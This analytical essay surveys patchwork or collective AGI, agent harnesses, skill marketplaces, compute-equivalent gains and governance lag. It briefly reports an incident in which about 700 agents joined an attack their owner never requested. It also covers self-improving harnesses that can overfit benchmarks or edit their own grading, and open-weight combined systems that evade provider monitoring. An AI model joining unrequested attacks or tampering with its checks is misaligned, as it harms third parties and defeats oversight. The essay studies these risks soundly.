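A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translation is a simple example, because the task ends when the system delivers the translated text. A translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, and might become better than any human translator, without needing to plan beyond the current text.

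A fixed collection of services can perform only the tasks it was built for. Drexler gets around this limit by counting the development of new services as a service too. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service would work out what the hospital needs, another would propose designs, others would train and test the software, and others would monitor it in use and arrange upgrades. Drexler argues that if the collection could produce a service for any task that came up, it would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though no single part would be general.

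He describes a feedback loop that could make the collection superintelligent, meaning far better than people at intellectual work. Advances in AI let people automate more human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, so it becomes more automated too, which brings further advances. The loop runs through the research process as a whole and doesn't require any system to rewrite itself. The argument is valid, but it assumes that AI can eventually take over every human task.

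He saw no need for a single agent in this process, because the tasks of AI research are only loosely connected. A system that designs chips doesn't also have to write benchmarks. An agent that did everything would need all the same abilities inside it, where they would be harder to inspect and test. It would also be no more useful to customers, who want a car driven or a theorem proved and don't care whether one system can do both. He also didn't think the services would together amount to a single agent. Some would compete and others would check each other's work, and a group can lack a consistent goal even if each member has one.

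### Would tools stay tools?

Before Drexler's 2019 report, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) and the essayist Gwern (2016) had given reasons to doubt that people would keep AI in this form. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) contrasts their worries with an early version of Drexler's view, which he had shared privately.

They worry that organisations will have an incentive to make their specialised tools more general, because the more tasks people hand over to an AI, the more it can do for them. An organisation that holds back may lose to competitors that don't. Everitt and colleagues add that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every tool in it is specialised.

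The online essay *Tools want to become agents* describes one way a tool that only gives advice could become an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may give it a large part in carrying out the work. If the user follows that plan, the tool will be acting as an agent as well as giving advice.

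Companies have since put their models into loops with tools and sold them as agents, much as Bostrom and Gwern feared. This only partly undermines Drexler's position, because his model always included agents as products with limited jobs. He also warned that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents joined an attack their owner had not asked for, which shows that a group can take up a goal nobody intended. But these were already agents, so the incident is weak evidence about collections of simple tools.

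His expectations about the component systems have proved less accurate. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating between languages, and he expected generality to remain difficult. A single base model can now translate, interpret images and write programs. His definition of a service still applies because it depends on what a system does, not how it is built, so a thousand services could all run on one base model with different instructions and tools. But that leaves much less reason to expect many different kinds of AI.

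### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Their hypothesis, from December 2025, is that it may first appear as a patchwork, in a future network of agents that each fall short of it. The argument has five premises:

1. AI skills are uneven, so different agents are good at different things.
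2. Specialised agents are cheaper than the most capable general model for most tasks.
3. Shared protocols let agents find each other's skills and combine them.
4. A better orchestrator could join the existing skills suddenly.
5. People might not recognise the result.

The first three are reasons to think a patchwork could form. The last two concern how much warning people would get.

That AI skills are uneven is hard to dispute. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can reason at PhD level on hard problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Some of their evidence is out of date, however. They say most models can't manage software tasks that take a person three hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. (These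 are the lengths of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time.)

A patchwork also needs agents whose weaknesses differ. If ten agents all misread the same kind of table, combining them doesn't help. Tomašev and colleagues expect differences to come partly from tools and partly from harnesses, since a harness built for one field can make an agent worse at others. A developer can remove many of these differences, though, by giving one agent more tools or a choice of harness.

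Whether specialists are cheaper depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a general agent costs $5 a task and fails 1% of the time, while a specialist costs $1 and fails 10% of the time. The specialist saves $4 a task but fails nine more times in every hundred, so the general agent is cheaper overall if fixing a failure costs more than about $44. A specialist that was also more accurate would be cheaper whatever failures cost. In the coding experiments of Samway and colleagues, cheap Luna workers were good value for planning, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the stronger model alone. This is evidence about cheap models more than about specialised ones, but it suggests that buyers will use both kinds of agent and keep the expensive one for the hard parts.

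Agents can already send requests through protocols such as MCP and A2A, and finding a suitable agent can be fast even in a huge network. Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space and services as tiles that each cover a group of similar tasks. A system finds a service by looking for the nearest ones, and he cites a method that could pick 100 near neighbours from more than ten million entries in milliseconds. It is harder to know whether a candidate is any good, and the protocols don't make its answers reliable. In Drexler's scheme, distances would predict performance, which requires records of how well services did on past tasks. In an open network, perhaps nobody has those records, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

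More connections may not produce more intelligence, either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that, given enough computing power, collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact. But in Wang and colleagues' flat teams, scores fell once the teams grew very large, probably because agents copied each other.

A better orchestrator can greatly improve performance on a single kind of task, as *AutoSwarm* did on the Plancraft puzzles. For general intelligence to arise this way, orchestration would have to improve performance in many fields at once, but Kim and colleagues found that a design that helped greatly with financial analysis did badly on the puzzles.

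A sudden change is possible even with no new orchestrator. Suppose every job needs ten different skills, chosen at random, and the network has a share c of all skills. The share of jobs it can do is

jobs covered = c^10

With 80% of the skills, the network can do 11% of the jobs. With 95% it can do 60%, and with 99% it can do 90%. Most of the gain comes from the last few skills, so steady progress in the individual agents could look like a jump in what the network can do. The same arithmetic applies to the skills of a single model.

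General intelligence that arose from a patchwork of agents might be hard to recognise, because developers usually test one system at a time, and a patchwork would have no launch date and perhaps no owner. A network that could do most human work would be extremely valuable, and its customers would notice, but they might credit the newest base model. Economic statistics could also be slow to reveal the change. Tomašev and colleagues note that new technologies such as electricity have tended to depress measured productivity at first, while firms reorganise around them.

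### Would one general model get there first?

The hypothesis is most vulnerable to progress in single models. If specialist agents make money, a developer can train its next general model on the same tasks. If the model learns them well, an orchestrator gains little by finding a specialist and can instead start another copy of the general model with different instructions. General intelligence would then come from one company's base model, and the swarm would mainly make the work faster.

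Many of the systems described so far are already built from copies of one model, including Moonshot's swarm and the teams that Park and colleagues tested on grid games. Noam Brown similarly thinks the base model deserves most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the agents may be copies and count this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But using copies weakens their first premise, because copies also have the same gaps in their skills.

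The reply is that a general model cannot absorb everything. Running the largest model on every small task may remain wasteful, so cheaper specialists could keep their customers. Some abilities also depend on permission rather than intelligence. A bank's payment system, for example, accepts instructions only from agents the bank has approved. Much useful information is private or changes too quickly for training to capture. No model can learn in advance how many crates of coffee a supplier will have in stock next Tuesday, but the supplier's agent can look it up that day. Tomašev and colleagues base part of their economic case on this idea of dispersed knowledge.

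This is a good argument that networks of agents will last, but a weaker one that general intelligence will belong to the network. The supplier's agent and the bank's agent could be copies of the same model, one with a stock database and the other with a payment tool. Together they could complete a purchase that neither could complete alone, but they would be combining access, and any general intelligence they had would be in the base model. Only the argument from cost gives a reason for skills, rather than access, to stay spread across agents, and it applies least to difficult tasks, where mistakes are expensive. A few general models with many different tools and permissions therefore seem more likely than many specialized models.

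Drexler instead replies that specialisation survives inside the general model. He describes a translation system from 2017 in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them. On this view, the work is still divided when a single model does a complicated job, but the division is harder to see.

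### Intelligence as something social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026) that intelligence has always belonged to groups, and that the usual picture of a single machine mind improving itself without limit is almost certainly wrong.

Their case is partly historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what others had learned without having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a way more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue this sequence through billions of people and far more agents, some of which will split into copies, divide up a problem and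 combine their results.

The other part concerns what happens inside one model. Evans and colleagues cite a study, co-written by two of them, of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In their written reasoning, these models produced something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Nobody had trained them to do this, and this conversational style also increases when researchers reward a base model only for correct answers. The researchers strengthened the style to test whether it caused the better answers, and Evans and colleagues conclude that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

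If so, debate is useful for reasoning, but that doesn't favour many agents over one. A model that can hold the whole debate in its own reasoning has less need for other agents, as the absorption objection predicts. The historical examples also have a limit. People needed institutions because one brain can hold only so much and nobody can copy a skilled person, whereas a developer can copy a model and make the next one larger. The scribe is still a good example of dispersed information, because the grain accounts depended on records from many places, which no one person could have gathered.

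### How would anyone know it had arrived?

Tomašev and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence for general intelligence in a network of agents. The first is that the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. The second is that some agents begin to exchange a lot of information and stay together over time, which might mean they are turning into what the researchers call an "intelligence core". The researchers would watch for sudden improvements in problem-solving, especially if the group was also gathering resources. But they accept that the change could be gradual, in which case monitors should follow the trend and not wait for a threshold.

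Showing that no member can do a task alone takes a lot of testing. To be reasonably sure that an agent's success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 straight failures. With 20 tasks in each of 30 fields, every member would need 180,000 attempts. Testers also can't try every possible team, since 100 agents can form almost four million groups of four. They would have to concentrate on groups that actually form. Somebody would also have to decide how many fields are enough, because Tomašev and colleagues don't specify a number.

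Maps of the network could help testers choose which groups to test. Making a map requires records of which agents exchanged messages, how much and for how long, and those records may belong to many companies. Group members are also hard to track because operators delete and restart agents, and agents can create copies or act through others. A cluster might therefore last for months even if no agent in it lasts a day. Tomašev and colleagues expect that methods designed for human social networks will need changes to handle this.

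Even a perfect map would show only where agents are active. A shop's agent and a payment agent might exchange thousands of messages a day without solving anything difficult. The message board in the Hugging Face incident was extremely busy, yet its agents spent days on a mistaken belief.

### Telling a collective ability from extra time

Suppose the four agents that write the bank's financial reports attempt 100 reports, and each agent spends one hour on each report. The bank then gives the same reports to one agent working alone, first with its usual tools and then with the whole team's tools and more time. The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes.

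| Who attempts the reports | Hours of agent work per report | Correct, outcome 1 | Correct, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own tools | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One agent with all the tools | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| One agent with all the tools | 4 | 68 | 46 |
| One agent with all the tools | 40 | 71 | 47 |
| Team of four | 4 | 70 | 70 |

In outcome 1, the team has no ability that its members lack, though a reader who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that it does. Sharing the tools accounts for 35 of the 65 extra reports, and four hours of work account for another 28. The remaining two are too few to be meaningful. The team's advantage is speed, because it can finish in about an hour what takes one agent four hours.

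In outcome 2, the lone agent stops improving at about 47 reports and does not catch up with the team even with extra time. The bank can then look for what the team has that the agent lacks. If C runs on a base model that is better at reading tables, the bank can give the lone agent that model. If the agent then gets 70 reports right, the skill came from C's model. But perhaps C's model is bad at trends, D's is bad at tables, and neither gets past 50 however long it works. The team would then have a collective ability that depends on two different models, which is a small-scale version of patchwork AGI, limited to one kind of task.

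If all four agents are copies of one model with the same tools, it is harder to explain why the group would keep outperforming a lone agent, because one agent could in principle do all four agents' work in turn. A lone agent that still falls behind probably has a poor harness, unless the job has a deadline or requires several actions at once.

The closest real case so far is the game LP85, where solo agents fell far behind teams of five even when the solo agents had extra actions. This resembles outcome 2, but every agent had the same base model, so it is more likely that communication helped the agents make better use of skills the model already had. The teams also gained in only a few of the games, which falls far short of the breadth the hypothesis requires.

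### Do human specialists count?

A network of agents might also fill gaps in its abilities by hiring people. If any human help is allowed, the idea of patchwork AGI becomes trivial, because a network that can ask a chemist, a lawyer and a plumber for help can do whatever those people can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider how much the people decide. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people only carry out physical tasks or narrow expert ones, the researchers would still call the system patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

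Evans and colleagues are less interested in this distinction. They expect most advanced systems to be what they call centaurs, mixtures of people and AI in which one person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, and the same person may join several such groups in a day. If intelligence was always collective, a mixed group is its latest form. That may describe how people will work, but it doesn't show whether the AI could manage without them.

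Removing the people one role at a time would help show whether the system depends on human judgement. Suppose the bank's agents pay an accountant to check one figure in each report. Without the accountant, the agents make a few more errors but still choose the companies, plan the analysis and write the conclusions, so the system would meet the weaker definition for this kind of work. It would not qualify if the reports became useless without a manager who normally tells the agents which companies matter and when to abandon a line of analysis.

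OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run does not meet even the weaker definition, which requires the agents to do all the coordination themselves. The agents may have produced the proof, but OpenAI's researchers did some of the coordination.

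## How much capability can be added without training a new model?

People can make an agent more capable without changing its base model by improving its tools, instructions or harness. A small company or a hobbyist can afford much of this work, so capability could in principle grow outside the laboratories that train base models. The gains are real and sometimes large, but it is harder to show that they accumulate or that outsiders produce most of them.

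### How decentralised tool assembly works

In decentralised tool assembly, many independent parties build new capabilities by combining existing models, tools and agents. Suppose an accountant writes instructions for finding a subsidiary's accounts in a company filing, adds a short script that extracts the figures, and publishes the package. Agent C, which extracts figures for the bank's financial report, finds the package in a registry and uses it with its document parser. If the combination works, the bank's developers can publish it too, and another company's agent can build on it.

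Developers call such a package a skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder containing written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates or examples. A skill does nothing until a harness gives the instructions to a model and runs any scripts. Because a skill consists of files, people can use the same one with many base models. Developers instead use MCP and A2A to connect to tools and agents that run on someone else's servers.

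Users share skills mostly through marketplaces. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes how users list, review, rank and adopt each other's skills there. Larger combinations spread in a similar way. For *AutoSwarm*, Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong organised copies of two existing agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and released the code for anyone to reuse.

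### How many tools and skills there are

The number of published skills is growing quickly. On 5 February 2026, *Agent Skills* (2026) counted 40,285 on one marketplace, skills.sh. By May, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) listed more than 90,000 there and more than 700,000 on another marketplace, SkillsMP. *SkillsBench* added the totals from all its sources and got 2,014,000.

Totals like these can count one skill several times, because marketplaces often list the same files. When *Context Matters* (2026) merged the listings of several marketplaces in March, 238,180 different skills remained. Fifteen repositories supplied 51% of the 56,245 skills that *@skills* (2026) collected, though some of these repositories re-host other people's work. Large companies also publish skills, including Amazon's cloud division (138) and Google (92).

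OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, grew even faster. Its first code appeared on 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the programmer Willison (2026). *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives 228,000 stars for the same month and notes that anyone could publish a skill for OpenClaw without formal review. According to the *ClawHub* listing on Product Hunt, OpenClaw's registry has more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads.

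These figures measure interest, not capability. A hundred thousand skills add little if most of them explain how to do things the base model can already do.

### What a good skill adds

*SkillsBench* tests 18 combinations of base model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written and selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science and smallest in mathematics, perhaps because training already covers mathematical methods well.

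Good skills sometimes raised pass rates more than a newer model did. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of tasks and its successor, Opus 4.8, passed 45.7% in the same harness. Skills raised Opus 4.7 to 53.1%. They also raised GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, from 32.7% to 58.4%, above the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 achieved without them. But GPT-5.5 reached 67.3% with the same skills, so a weaker model keeps this kind of lead only until users of the stronger one adopt the skills too.

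A skill picked from a marketplace would probably help less than those in the test, where each task came with relevant skills. An agent searching a marketplace has to find them among hundreds of thousands. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. When agents wrote their own skills, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills, so human expertise accounted for much of the benefit. Decentralised tool assembly can speed up only if gains build up as people combine and republish each other's skills, and the experiment does not show whether this happens.

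### Converting gains into training compute

A gain of ten points can be minor on one test and enormous on another. To compare enhancements, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an enhancement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the enhancement. If a model with a search tool matches one without it that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5.

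The best-known estimates come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They calculated the gains from other researchers' published results. For most of the enhancements they studied, achieving the same improvement through more training would take over 5 times as much training compute, and for some over 20 times.

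| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| WebGPT, a model trained to browse the web | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | The same |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
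| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Toolformer, a language model trained to use external tools, had 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion and took an estimated 20 times as much compute to train. By that estimate, tool use improved performance at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

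More training improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator improves only its arithmetic, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. Gains from different enhancements also can't simply be multiplied together. Cleaning the training data produced a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and over 67 on maths tests. When researchers also chose among the model's answers by vote, the combined gain was over 2,000 in maths but only a little over 6 in science and engineering. Several of these figures are lower bounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two enhancements can reinforce each other on one task and overlap almost completely on another.

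Davidson and colleagues warn that many more people can afford such enhancements than can afford to train a leading model. A rule that counted only the compute in the original training run would miss these gains. However, three of the four enhancements in the table involve some extra training of the model or a checker, and an outsider can't further train a commercial model unless its provider offers that service. The fourth, LATS, needed no training, but each use cost about 80 times as much.

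Later estimates mostly concern work inside laboratories. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that training models to reason step by step and letting them think longer produced a gain of a factor of around 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100.

An enhancement's value can fade quickly as training methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, an enhancement worth a 20-fold increase in training compute equals about 9 to 13 months of progress in training methods. Anyone who waited that long could train an equally good model with the original amount of compute and without the enhancement.

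### How much depends on the harness

More recent studies of harnesses usually hold the base model fixed and report the change in score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that writes a full plan before acting, and one with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, excluding runs affected by a software bug. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

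Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results didn't support this. The comparison has two weaknesses. The simple loop had different web tools from the other harnesses. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so a harness that made them plan may have replaced planning they would normally do themselves.

Results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, fit the prediction better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With the much stronger Opus 4.5, a harness of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%.

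*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found the same on machine-learning projects. In each comparison, every system had the same base model, hardware and 24-hour limit. A single agent that could read and write files and run code matched or beat four elaborate harnesses on every leading model tested. The only exception was the smaller Gemma 4, on which one elaborate harness did better, but not by a clear margin.

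In the same experiments, letting the model run its own code helped far more than anything else. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that companies now train models to do what harness designers used to program by hand, such as deciding which approach to try next. A harness therefore seems to matter most when it gives a model something essential it lacked. After that, more layers of planning or search may add little.

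Even small additions can help, though usually with a trade-off. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a minor change to an agent's instructions that raised its average score in all four set-ups on the unfamiliar grid games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent also used more tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of information and how much from more computing.

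### Two ARC cases

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

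The second score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, which was 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using two features with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already found that they could make a big difference to an earlier model. They work largely by letting the model reuse work that it would otherwise have to repeat. The higher score shows that a harness can have an enormous effect, but it is poor evidence that outsiders can make similar progress, because OpenAI designed the features and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning they preserve.

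Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the developers' open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This would be much better evidence if both scores are for the same games and the developers didn't adapt the harness to those games, because people outside Anthropic would then have raised an Anthropic model's score by almost 70 points. However, the developers are making this claim about their own product.

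The other ARC case involves ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples. In early February 2026, a system that Johan Land had built independently, on top of existing base models, held the top score of 72.9%. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Land's result shows that someone outside the laboratories can lead on a prominent test, though a laboratory can quickly retake the lead. His own contribution is only the amount by which his system outscores the same base models given as much computing.

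A few results allow a direct comparison between changing what surrounds a model and changing the model itself.

| Test | Same model, different surroundings | Same surroundings, different model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 0.8 points: a more elaborate harness for Opus 4.5 | 24.0 points: Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 |
| SkillsBench, from Li and colleagues | 11.1 points: skills for Opus 4.7 | 3.6 points: Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, without skills |
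| ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize and TNW | 37.2 points: OpenAI's features for Astra | 54.9 points: GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra |

The last column depends on how far apart the two models are. Opus 4.8 was one version newer than Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.5 came about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Additions by outsiders can add more capability than a minor model upgrade, but the larger upgrades in the table added more than the changes around the model did.

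### Harnesses that improve themselves

Agents can do some of this work on their own harnesses. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly runs an agent on a set of tasks, looks for recurring failures, proposes changes to the harness code, tests them and keeps those that pass.

The system also has to distinguish faults in the harness from limits of the model. The harness is at fault if the model finds the right fix but an editing tool rejects its format. If every tool works and the model still gets the logic wrong on every attempt, changing the harness is unlikely to help.

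In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three base models improve their own harnesses on three benchmarks. All nine resulting harnesses did better than the original, by up to 40.6 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose records the models never saw, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9% and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. The changes were mostly practical. MiniMax M2.5's new harness got it to create required files earlier and break off unproductive series of tool calls, while GLM-5's preserved settings from one command to the next.

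These gains probably overstate what the method would add to a good existing product. The original harness was minimal, so some of the improvement may only reproduce what human engineers already do. The unseen tasks were also not a fully independent test, because Zhang and colleagues accepted a change only if it did not lower the score on them. That rule favours changes that happened to do well on those tasks.

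The same problem affects this whole line of research, because a system that tries hundreds of changes on the same tasks may find ways to pass them without becoming better at others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore proposes comparing such systems with simple repeated attempts given the same budget. Shah and Kathrotia found that rewriting a whole harness at once often overfits or breaks parts that worked, while small, separately tested changes worked better and used fewer tokens. They also advise keeping the grading software where the agent can't edit it.

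There may also be a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, assume that each base model has a maximum quality that no harness can exceed. Then:

total of all future gains ≤ maximum quality − current quality

Suppose an agent's quality is scored from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.4 and could reach at most 0.8 with its current model. Its total gains can't exceed 0.4, so it could improve by 0.05 a round for at most eight rounds. Scoring above 0.8 would require a better model.

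The conclusion follows from the assumption, but nobody knows how high the maximum is for any real model. Progress towards it may also be uneven. For example, an agent that writes a script to test parts of a program separately may suddenly be able to make many repairs that it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would add such abilities one at a time to a fixed model, but they have not run it.

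Some systems change the model too. The agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rewrite only their own code, but *SIA* (2026) starts updating the model's parameters once changes to the harness stop helping. Updating the parameters could raise the limit on what the system can do, but it is a form of training.

### What outsiders still depend on

Much of an agent's skill comes from the training its model received in the laboratory, and a harness can't easily replace that training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested how well agents could improve small language models by training them further. In the same open-source harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.3%, while GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between 7.2% and 9.3%. The laboratories' own harnesses mostly produced higher scores than the open-source one, but Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both.

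Combined agents also share the base model's errors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 bug-fixing tasks to 30 agents that ran on two Claude models and received varying feedback. All 30 agents failed on some of the same tasks, and a majority vote would have failed on 23 of the 55. Models from different companies might fail on different tasks, but the experiment didn't test this. Good tests can catch a shared mistake, but they don't give the agents knowledge that none of them has.

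Finally, outsiders who use a commercial model need its provider's continued permission. The provider can close their account, retire the model or change it in a way that disrupts a harness tuned to it, so one company can disable a combined system even if it supplied only the base model.

### How open-weight models change this

Nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If a provider cut off a system that used a leading model, the system's builders could immediately switch to an open-weight model, losing some capability. If the lag stayed the same, they could expect to recover that loss in about four months. The switch might be harder than this suggests, because which model performs better can depend on the harness. *Mingbird* (2026)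 cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another.

Open-weight models also let outsiders use enhancements that require extra training, including several that Davidson and colleagues studied. All three models in the Self-Harness experiments were open-weight, so other groups can repeat the method without asking a provider. Smaller models do not need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that, within a year, leading performance reaches models that run on a consumer graphics card.

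Outsiders still depend on the companies that train these models. A company can't take back a model it has released, but it can keep the next one private. If the main developers of open-weight models did that, the lag would grow, and better harnesses could make up for it only as far as the older models' capabilities allowed.

Open-weight models also make misuse harder to prevent. A combined system can do what none of its components would do alone. If it runs on downloaded models, no model provider can notice the misuse or cut off access.

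## Could capability gains outrun governance?

Nobody needs approval to combine existing models, tools and agents, and legislators wrote most AI rules with single models in mind. The argument that capability could outrun governance has four premises:

1. People can assemble new capability from existing parts within months.
2. Rules take years to make, and most attach to particular models, developers or amounts of training compute.
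3. The growth may go unnoticed.
4. Correcting a problem late is costly.

All four conditions have to hold. If governments noticed the growth early, they could start writing rules before much harm occurred. A delay of a few years would matter little if problems were easy to correct late.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The mismatch between fast technology and slow rules is known as the pacing problem. Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant and two colleagues, gives two reasons for the gap. Legislators tend to write laws as if technology will stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

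David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to know what to change. Once the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads.

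Because forecasts of harm will often be wrong, Collingridge recommended keeping control by making decisions that people can easily reverse. Applying that standard to a combination of agents means asking whether anyone can still switch it off or withdraw its parts.

### Can capability grow within months?

The parts of orchestrated systems spread within months, as OpenClaw did, but nobody has a long record of how much capability combining them adds. People who argue that AI is outpacing the law usually cite METR's time horizons, which don't measure that gain.

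To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The 50% horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. Over a longer period:

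growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time in months)

An agent with a one-hour time horizon would reach about 11 hours in two years if the horizon doubled every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubled every four months.

The measurements behind these trends are imprecise. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers on the original project gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, as large as two years of growth at the slower rate. The long-run trend is more reliable than any single figure because it covers several orders of magnitude.

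The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

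The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. Time horizons also don't measure danger. An agent might spend a day tidying up a program without putting anyone at risk, but it could delete a company's database in a minute.

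The most serious limitation of the argument about assembled capability is that the time-horizon trend mainly reflects better base models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth to greater reliability, recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use, which developers largely train into the model. Harnesses contribute something, since METR chooses a suitable one for each model. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. A swarm that solved them all in an hour would therefore not raise the measured horizon.

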